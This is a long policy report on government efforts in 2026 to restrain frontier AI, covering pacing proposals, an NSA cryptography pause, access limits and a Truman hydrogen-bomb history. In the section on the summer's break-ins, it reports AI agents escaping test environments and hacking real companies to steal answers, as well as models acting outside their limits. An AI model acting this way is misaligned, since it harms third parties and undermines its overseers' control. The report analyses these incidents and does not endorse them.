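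Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. Inspectors would have to distinguish chips that run existing models, which the scheme allows, from chips that train new ones. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results, already makes this harder because the model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers.

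The draft also acknowledges that the treaty would give up the American lead, cost industry money and risk leaking sensitive information. An agency that agreed with all four judgments needed for a halt might accept these drawbacks, but one concerned mainly about China would reject the treaty because it would give up the lead.

### What a limit would measure

Most industry proposals in 2026 were to limit the pace of AI development. In an open letter on July 28, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The employees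 asked for the means to slow down if necessary, a more modest request than an actual slowdown.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

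A limit on the pace of AI development has to be set on something measurable. Computing power is the usual choice because inspectors can count chips, but it is a proxy for what the limit is meant to control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which is how well a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in the text. A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between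 two equally likely tokens.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, David Manheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at scores between about 0.68 and 0.7. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning.

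There might not be much time to reach it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. A developer would have taken eleven months to cross Pachocki's window at the old rate but would take about seven weeks at the new one, which is very little time for a government to test a model, let alone consult Beijing.

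On November 30 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, adopted the idea, proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. A security agency would want to know all three before it considered the proposal a limit.

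Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own scores, but objected that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's scale of overall capability, against 149 for o3. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

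Kaplan also argued that a developer could easily make its score look worse without weakening the model, and that a cap would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. He thinks that kind of training is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

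OpenAI's record supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores although they came almost three years apart. A regulator who tracked only perplexity would have seen hardly any progress.

Perplexity scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Manheim notes that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Averaging over characters would remove that difference, but both companies would still have to use the same text, and OpenAI measured its models on its own private code. Treaty limits based on perplexity would be even harder to check, since satellites can't measure it and inspectors would need access to the model itself. Perplexity is probably a better guide to ability than chip counts when comparing models that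 one company trained in similar ways, but a rival could check chip counts much more easily.

### Warning from a laboratory at home

An American laboratory could lose control of a model without breaking any treaty, and American intelligence might be slow to find out. The law restricts spying on American companies and citizens, so an agency cannot watch American laboratories as freely as it watches Chinese ones. Government testers may see a finished model before its release, but the problem could start earlier, during training.

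The agency would depend mostly on the company to learn of a problem. Managers might report it, or an employee might if the managers refused. A federal system for reporting incidents would help only after somebody inside had recognized one. Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in each company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. They would report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic has voluntarily begun embedding such evaluators.

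METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of such access. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, one of the warning signs for an intelligence recursion. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An agency with security clearances could perhaps see the redacted evidence, but it would still have to interpret it, and METR reported that much of it had several plausible explanations.

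Emergency planners have concentrated on what happens after a warning is raised. Under RAND's recommendations to the British government, officials would know what to look for and whom to call, but not which sign should halt a training run. Practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology noticed the same gap in Washington.

So far, companies have decided for themselves whether to pause. Constantin reports that, by OpenAI's account, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped a test environment, and did so "at a real competitive cost". The pause suggests that a warning can lead to restraint on development, at least briefly. But no agreed rule required it, and another company could have continued after the same event.

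A rule might require a company to stop the run if a model disables its own monitoring, notify a named official within a day, and restart only after outside testers have found the cause. Nuclear power plants have roughly similar operating limits, which require a shutdown when safety equipment fails. But AI researchers often do not know what a strange result means for the next model, whereas nuclear engineers mostly know what a failed pump means for the reactor. An AI company that stopped for every strange result would soon fall behind those that did not. Officials might therefore prefer to decide case by case, but then they would have to argue about the evidence and the cost of stopping while the model was still running.

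## What security agencies did about frontier AI in 2026

In 2026 American officials asked AI companies to stop some of their research. By most accounts the request came from the National Security Agency (NSA) and covered the mathematics of code-breaking, which is the agency's specialty. Officials also barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models and reportedly turned back several others. After a summer in which AI models broke into other people's computers, President Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new AI task force. Fear of losing control of AI explains some of these actions, but less than the headlines suggested.

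### The request to pause cryptography research

Encryption protects a message by forcing anyone without the key to solve a very hard mathematical problem. One common method, RSA, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product alone. Another relies on the arithmetic of elliptic curves. Nobody has proved that these problems have no shortcut, but people trust the methods because mathematicians have searched for decades without finding a good enough one.

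By the summer of 2026, AI companies were also using their models to work on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

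A cryptographic discovery can be serious without being an emergency. The best publicly known attack on P-256, an elliptic curve used across much of the internet, takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A computer that performed a billion billion steps per second would need about ten trillion years. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone found a method that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but the same computer would still need some 40,000 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps, it would need two weeks. Nobody has published the size of the shortcuts the companies found, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show why officials might worry more about the next improvement than the last one.

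On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) places the request some weeks before that report. Two people told Reuters that Google had also paused. Google's work had nearly stopped in November, according to the Reuters report carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), and one of the two people said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

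All these accounts of the pause rely on anonymous sources, and the accounts differ. VandeHei attributes the request to "the Trump administration" and is unsure whether every company complied, while Reuters' sources said that the NSA had asked all three companies to pause and that all three had done so.

The government and the companies have confirmed much of the background. On December 2, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) wrote in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that American "SI" companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which here means AI.) They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed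 to resist a future quantum computer. The agency was more worried in that release, which Tsai quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), and wrote of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They neither announced nor denied a pause. The new safeguards cover both internal and commercial models, so if they also bind the companies' own researchers, they would have some of the effect of a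 pause.

The closest thing to an on-the-record confirmation came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In a podcast broadcast on December 6, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government had "correctly" decided that it would determine how such work proceeds and "who sees what when".

Barrett reported on December 8 that the NSA denied slowing AI. That denial could be true even if the agency had asked for a pause in one narrow field, since the companies went on training and selling models.

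The request probably happened. Several news organizations reported it from their own sources, and the companies didn't deny it on December 5, when they had an obvious chance to. It is less clear how far each company complied. Anthropic published other cryptography research on November 30, so if its work had been on hold since October, either that research was already finished or the pause had exceptions. Nobody has named a law that would have let the government enforce the request.

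### Whether pausing the research made anyone safer

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued that week against slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she supported careful disclosure but warned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement to support the point that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They added that cryptographers trust a system because it has survived repeated attempts to break it, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act.

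The companies' experience supports her. If two laboratories working separately found weaknesses within a few months, a third probably could too. The companies didn't say they had found the same weaknesses, which would have been stronger evidence.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", he said. One of Reuters' anonymous sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the gap is the same in cryptography, the pause had already used up about two-thirds of the American lead.

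The case for a pause depends on how China would get the results. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal them, and points out that the laboratories are responsible for their own security. A pause would help against theft, because spies can't steal a method that nobody has developed. Goldwasser's argument is about independent discovery, which a pause does little to prevent. An official who thought theft much more likely than independent discovery could reasonably ask for a pause.

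A second argument for delay comes from the NSA's December 2 release. Adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, and new encryption can't protect a diplomatic cable that someone copied in 2024. The longer a shortcut for breaking the old encryption stays undiscovered, the less useful those recordings will be when someone decrypts them.

A pause also gives organizations time to migrate to new encryption, but perhaps not enough. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027. Most banks, hospitals and government offices will presumably take longer than these two wealthy technology companies, and a 90-day lead would run out well before they finished. So the pause is most useful as a supplement to migration, which is roughly how the government used it, since the NSA was urging faster migration at the same time.

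Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering more lasting rules and had shown them to the companies. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see significant code-breaking findings first, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The rules would be the strictest American controls on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed.

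The companies employ many foreign researchers, some of whom might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts insist that such controls would harm national security. The companies have a commercial interest in saying so, but most of the independent experts don't.

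### Whether the NSA had secrets of its own to protect

A weakness in widely used encryption gives the NSA an opportunity to break foreign communications, but it also endangers the American government communications that the agency protects.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and had been using them. The NSA says it is the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and almost nothing is public about what they have achieved since the Second World War. If the NSA did know, the companies had stumbled on one of its most valuable secrets, and a pause would have helped protect what remained of it. Soghoian doesn't claim to have evidence of this, and says that only people with access to classified information could answer the question.

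The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws that its agencies find. Soghoian thinks it favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics itself. If he is right, the NSA could have kept such a discovery secret without having to justify the decision to officials whose main job is protecting the public.

The NSA's public conduct is some evidence against the theory. It is urging everyone to replace the affected encryption, which will gradually make any weakness it was using useless. VandeHei adds that the agency issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. But the secret may already have been lost once several companies knew about the problem, in which case the NSA gave up little by issuing a warning.

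Officials have not disclosed the details. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, issued a short statement on December 3 that named no affected algorithm. Soghoian understands that the people who know more have promised secrecy, and he describes outsiders trying to work out the problem from clues in the NSA's guidance. The first warnings were confusing enough that an unnamed American official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (*The world is not ending*, 2026) that people did not need to hoard food.

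An agency that only wanted to keep criminals from exploiting a flaw would also withhold the details, so the secrecy does not show what motivated the pause.

### Access limits on Claude Mythos

Earlier in the year, officials had restrained frontier AI in a different way, by limiting who could use it. The first limit came from a company, Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic cited a leap in the model's ability to hack computers. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic's caution therefore had some basis in the model's abilities and was not only good publicity.

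On June 9 the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The ban sorted people by nationality, so it would have stopped a Canadian hospital's security team but not an American criminal. That makes much more sense if officials wanted to keep a capability from foreign states than if they wanted to prevent misuse in general. But when Mythos 5 later returned only to approved American organizations, most Americans were excluded too, which suggests that by then officials were also thinking about misuse at home.

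Both measures concerned what a person could do with a model that worked as intended, and neither depended on doubts about whether Anthropic could control its models.

### The models that nobody has named

VandeHei also reports that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, this was the most far-reaching restraint of the year, because a security agency had repeatedly intervened in companies' decisions about releasing their own models.

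It is also the least documented, since VandeHei names no model, company, date or official. He attributes the rejections to "the administration", so the NSA may have made the decisions itself or only supplied test results to someone in the White House or the Commerce Department. He says it is unclear why the government keeps the reviews quiet. The other reports on the cryptography pause do not independently confirm the rejections, and they are hard to reconcile with the NSA's later statement that it isn't slowing AI.

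The wording is also ambiguous. A "rejected" model might be one that officials asked a company not to release, one they sent back for more safeguards, or one an agency declined to buy. Declining to buy a model would hardly count as restraint. "Pulled back" suggests that some people already had access, as they did to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the public episode in June may account for some of the "several".

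The legal authority is just as unclear. Classified testing under the June executive order is voluntary for companies, so under that order alone a rejection would only be advice. The government could back that advice with trade controls, as the Commerce Department's ban showed, or with its power as a customer. It had already threatened to compel Anthropic that year in their dispute over military uses. A company that remembered this might treat advice as an order without checking its legal basis. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's task force was relying on existing law to get companies to behave responsibly, which suggests that officials thought they already had enough power.

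The most important missing fact is why officials objected to these models. They might worry about misuse if a model was too good at hacking, or about control if it ignored its testers' instructions. VandeHei describes the NSA's part in these reviews as involvement in "AI safety", which could cover either concern.

### The summer's break-ins

In July the public learned that OpenAI agents had escaped from a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. The test environment should have had no connection to the internet, but the agents broke into a real company's systems to steal the answers.

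Other developers then reported similar events. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it saw no attempt to hide anything. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

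These incidents were fairly mild losses of control. The models acted outside their developers' intentions, but people could still shut them down, and the known harm was small. They would belong in the category Stix and colleagues call deviation. The incidents mattered to officials partly because the danger was no longer hypothetical, and partly because governments sometimes heard about incidents late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

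Leah Siskind studies hostile uses of AI at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank with hawkish views on China and Iran, and used to help run an AI unit at the Department of Homeland Security. In August 2026, Siskind responded to the break-in with *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* in The National Interest. The article argues that OpenAI described the break-in as something that happened to it, even though people at the company had lowered the models' safety limits for the test, designed the sealed environment and supplied the tool that let the agents reach the internet. It argues that somebody could have reviewed and prevented each of these decisions.

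Siskind sees the danger in American companies, but the article's remedy is stronger federal oversight so that security keeps up with innovation. This does not require development to slow down. If careless engineering was the cause, better engineering should fix the problem. A safety researcher might answer that some of the trouble came from the models' own behavior, as Anthropic concluded about its four cases, and that a better-sealed test would contain this behavior without removing it.

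Siskind is also unimpressed by the industry's warnings. By her account, Anthropic said in June that its models were close to improving themselves without human help and that the world needed a temporary pause, while the companies kept accelerating. A company that calls for a pause and keeps building looks evasive to a reader who already distrusts Silicon Valley. One analyst's article doesn't establish what security hawks in general think, but it shows that someone can take AI escapes seriously, blame American laboratories for them and call for supervision.

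### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's response to the industry began with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on September 29. "Super Intelligence" here again means AI in general. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), an Associated Press report, says companies would effectively police themselves under the accord. Trump has called it "morally binding", which implies that nobody can enforce it in court.

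On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. VandeHei thinks the NSA's quiet work on AI models almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency, though this seems to be his own inference. Trump described the group's purpose mainly as keeping America in the lead.

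The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it then had 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI, which puts the deadline at February 12, 2027. At the meeting, members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and other dual uses, and on "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules.

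That last phrase is the clearest sign that loss of control had reached the agenda of an intelligence chief with some power to act on it, but it is only a phrase in a study plan. "Model control" could refer to whether people can stop a model or to who has authority over it, the issue in the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. The word "accountability" also suggests that the study will cover the companies' conduct, as Siskind wanted.

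The same week, the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is building a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards) and other problems. The named examples are mostly things that outsiders do to a model or a company, but the system could also cover a model that escapes by itself, and the task force's first case implies that it should.

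Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on implementing the accord. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards they will check against are due. This gives the companies an opportunity to pick auditors who will interpret the standards generously, though the earlier deadline may just be meant to get people in place.

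An audit can lead to restraint if a bad result stops a company from continuing, but neither the accord nor the December deadlines are known to include such a rule. For now, they give officials more information and a promise they can cite. Clayton cited it on December 5, as the encryption warnings unsettled markets, when he reminded the companies that they had promised in the accord to act responsibly.

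### Which motives the record supports

Officials may have acted to guard state secrets, keep capabilities from China, stop misuse, or avoid losing control of AI. Several of these motives could lead to the same action, so the matches in this table are judgments about which motive fits best.

| Action | Form of restraint | Best-supported motive |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on foreign nationals using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Limit on access | Keeping capabilities from foreign states |
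| Return of Mythos 5 to approved US organizations only | Limit on access | Stopping misuse |
| Request to pause cryptography research | Limit on one line of research | Keeping discoveries from China and other attackers |
| Clearances and a first look for the NSA (under consideration) | Limit on access and on one line of research | Guarding state secrets |
| Rejection or withdrawal of several models (reported) | Probably a limit on access | Unknown |
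| Accord, incident reports, audits and the control study | None so far | Partly fear of losing control |

The cryptography pause is the strongest restraint for which there is good evidence, and fear of losing control does not seem to have played any part in it. The models had done what their researchers asked. Officials were alarmed by the result, which would have been just as alarming if a human mathematician had found it. The NSA could therefore ask for a pause without accepting one of the four judgments, that AI could escape control, but it did need to believe that China would not gain from the pause. Soghoian and Goldwasser give good reasons to doubt that.

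The proposed clearances suggest a concern with state secrets more than the pause does, because limiting what customers can ask a model would be enough to hinder criminals. Seeing findings first would also give the NSA something it could use. But no official has explained the proposals, and an agency might want to see a finding first only to decide how urgently to warn people.

Fear of losing control is easiest to see in the response to the break-ins, where the complaint was partly about the models' own misbehavior. Yet that response has not led to any limits so far. OpenAI decided on its own to halt training temporarily in September, and there is no public sign that an agency asked it to.

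Officials might have acted first on cryptography because it was much easier to restrain, even if they feared loss of control just as much as the loss of secrets. The NSA has more expertise in cryptography than any other part of the government, and the request affected a small group of researchers at three companies and cost those companies little revenue. Post-quantum encryption already exists and people only have to install it, so a pause could plausibly end once enough of them had. Loss of control has no such remedy, and an agency that asked for a pause until models were controllable could not say when it would end.

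The task force also has until February to finish its work, and the science advisers may recommend something stronger than reports and audits. Until then, the reported rejections are the most likely example of officials restraining AI because they feared losing control of it. No one who knows the testers' reasons has disclosed them, but if they rejected even one of those models because they could not make it obey, it would be the first known case of a security agency holding back American AI for that reason.

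## Why alarm can lead to racing or secret state control instead of limits

In January 1950 President Harry Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, a weapon his government's leading scientific advisers had called a threat to the future of the human race. Hardly anyone in the debate denied the danger. Truman went ahead because he believed the Soviet Union could build the bomb too. Officials who fear losing control of AI could reason the same way. They could also keep dangerous AI from the public and rivals while the state continued to develop it in secret.

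### The scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in late August 1949, nearly a year earlier than any American intelligence estimate had forecast, according to *The Formative Years*, the Pentagon's official history of the period. Truman announced the test on September 23. Within two weeks, Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made America's nuclear weapons, was urging an intensive effort to get ahead by developing a hydrogen bomb.

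The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the first atomic bombs. On October 30 the General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority program. In the same report they asked for more bomb material and more work on battlefield atomic weapons, so they were not opposed to nuclear weapons as such.

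They objected to this bomb because its power had no upper limit. Adding more deuterium, which was cheap, would make a larger explosion. A bomb small enough for an aircraft might devastate hundreds of square miles, so using it would mostly kill civilians. They thought an energetic program had a better than even chance of success within five years, but warned that the only way to find out whether a design worked was to build and detonate it.

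The members disagreed about what to do if the Soviet Union went ahead. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote in a majority annex that the bomb "should never be produced". They argued that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if Moscow ever used the weapon. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the bomb even more strongly in a minority annex, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could very probably detect a Soviet test without sending inspectors into the country.

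The majority believed that the United States would do better by holding back, no matter what the Soviet Union did. Fermi and Rabi's position was closer to what game theorists call a trust dilemma.

### The argument that defeated them

The commissioners split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb and sent the question to the president. Lilienthal's (1949) covering note, *Memorandum for the President by the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, set out what all five accepted. About ten hydrogen bombs might pollute the atmosphere to a dangerous extent. A ship could carry a bigger bomb than any aircraft could, which might leave the United States, with its long coasts, more exposed than the Soviet Union. And by 1956 the program might not greatly increase the area that the United States could destroy. But the commissioners agreed that the Soviet Union could probably develop the bomb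 about as quickly as the United States.

Gordon Dean, one of the two commissioners in the minority, focused on that last point. He wrote that publicly renouncing the bomb would "grant to the USSR a potential monopoly". Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international controls first, and to build the bomb if that failed. Henry Smyth, a physicist in the majority, answered that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

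On November 23, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. They argued that an American decision to abstain would not stop others from developing it, and that these considerations, along with the bomb's possible value as a deterrent and in war, "decisively outweigh" any moral objection. The Office of the Secretary of Defense observes that only one of their arguments, that one hydrogen bomb might replace several atomic bombs, bore directly on military usefulness. The chiefs were mostly thinking about deterrence, diplomacy and what the Soviets might be doing.

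Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, thought the scientists had contradicted themselves by calling the weapon uniquely terrible while claiming that ordinary atomic bombs were an adequate answer to it. By his figures, it would take about 143 atomic bombs to match one hydrogen bomb that destroyed 1,000 square miles. But both claims can be true, because once a country can destroy its enemy's main cities, extra destructive power adds little to deterrence, though it may add a good deal to the danger for everybody. To act on this, however, a president would have had to accept a weaker weapon than the enemy's a few months after the enemy had surprised him.

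Strauss accepted much of the scientists' description of the hydrogen bomb. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, he said he was impressed by the argument that it was a weapon of mass destruction on an unprecedented scale. But he added that scientists had described the atomic bomb in similar terms in 1941, and the United States had built it.

The last meeting was at the White House on January 31, 1950. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, began to explain his objections. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's account, Truman interrupted to ask, "Can the Russians do it?" When they all said yes, he said this left the United States no choice, and approved the work.

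The scientists therefore lost on the last of the four judgments, that a rival would not profit from the limit. They had offered an answer, but it depended on how a president felt about being behind. They also could not give Truman much assurance about Soviet conduct, because their proposed detection method would work only once the Soviet Union had a bomb to test. Arneson, a State Department official who drafted the final recommendations, later told an interviewer that he and his senior colleagues had all been "of a mind that there really wasn't any choice". He believed that Moscow would never have accepted an agreement that let inspectors into its territory. Nobody tested this belief with the hydrogen bomb because, as an essay in The New York Review of Books points out, neither government ever asked the other about a mutual limit.

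The Joint Chiefs were right on one important point, because American restraint in January 1950 could not have kept the Soviet Union from starting its own hydrogen bomb project. That project had apparently begun around November 1, 1949, three months before Truman's decision.

### How a feasibility study became a weapons program

Truman's order on the hydrogen bomb was narrower than the headlines implied. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to "continue its work" on every kind of atomic weapon, the hydrogen bomb among them, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Privately, he had directed the commission to find out whether the bomb was technically feasible. The Joint Chiefs themselves had advised against a crash program.

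A paragraph in an earlier draft of the recommendations would have put off any decision on producing the bomb in quantity until officials had reviewed national strategy. Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson had it removed. Lilienthal objected that research during the review would destroy any faint hope of preventing the weapon. Officials saw this problem too, and the terms of reference for the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the strategy review that Truman ordered along with the bomb, include the question of whether a program to determine feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions".

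On February 2, 1950, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos laboratory and spied for Moscow. Two American generals thought the Soviets might already have a hydrogen bomb in production. The Joint Chiefs dropped their earlier caution, and on March 10, 38 days after the American program was restricted to a feasibility study, Truman approved preparations to produce the bomb's materials in quantity.

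An official who would build a more capable AI model only to learn whether people can control it faces a similar difficulty. The experiment produces the model the official is worried about and a team that wants to continue, and a rival may hear of it. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can learn something about control from existing models, whereas the advisers in 1949 thought that only a full test could settle their question.

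The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, about 33 months after Truman's decision. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some hydrogen-bomb features in August 1953, and one of more than a megaton (the force of a million tons of TNT) in November 1955. If the United States had waited for the August 1953 test before starting, and had then taken the same 33 months, it would have had its bomb in May 1956, about six months after the Soviets. The gap might have been even shorter, because the Soviets worked faster after the American test and the Americans could have continued theoretical work while they waited. During those six months the United States would still have had a large atomic arsenal.

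Nobody could have known those dates in 1950, and an intelligence service that had just failed to foresee the first Soviet bomb could not have promised them. Still, the calculation suggests that Truman had more of a choice than he thought. It also shows how much such a choice depends on how long a lead the rival could gain. A six-month lead in hydrogen bombs might have been tolerable, since neither side could have used so short a lead to disarm the other. People who expect AI to improve itself very quickly would say that a six-month lead in AI could be decisive.

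### Weapons that armed forces held back

Armed forces have sometimes left a weapon unused even in a war for survival. In *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro (1995) tried to explain why Britain and Germany observed some limits and broke others during the Second World War. He compared submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of cities and the use of poison gas. Before the war, both countries had endorsed rules against the submarine attacks and poison gas, and many people expected all three to begin immediately.

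Legro found that the culture of the military organization responsible, meaning its shared beliefs about how to fight, best predicted what each side did. The German submarine arm had prepared to attack trade, and it abandoned the rules protecting merchant crews early in the war. The Royal Navy's leaders focused on battleships and were slower to use submarines that way. Britain's Royal Air Force firmly believed that bombing an enemy's homeland could win a war, so it pressed for such attacks. Neither country's army much liked gas, which slowed its own troops and did not fit its idea of a war of movement. Both sides had large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other.

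Fear of retaliation surely contributed to the restraint on gas, but each side could also expect retaliation for bombing cities, and the restraint on that did not last. Legro's account fits what happened in July 1944, when German flying bombs were falling on London and Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with gas. They advised against it, and he gave way, complaining that he could not fight the parsons and the warriors at once.

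If Legro is right, the organizations a military creates for AI matter a great deal. Officers who distrust unpredictable weapons may also distrust AI. But an organization built around autonomous weapons will promote people who believe in them, as the German submarine arm did with submarines. The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September 2026 could become such an organization. His AI strategy, which treats delay as the greater danger, also pushes the whole department's culture in that direction.

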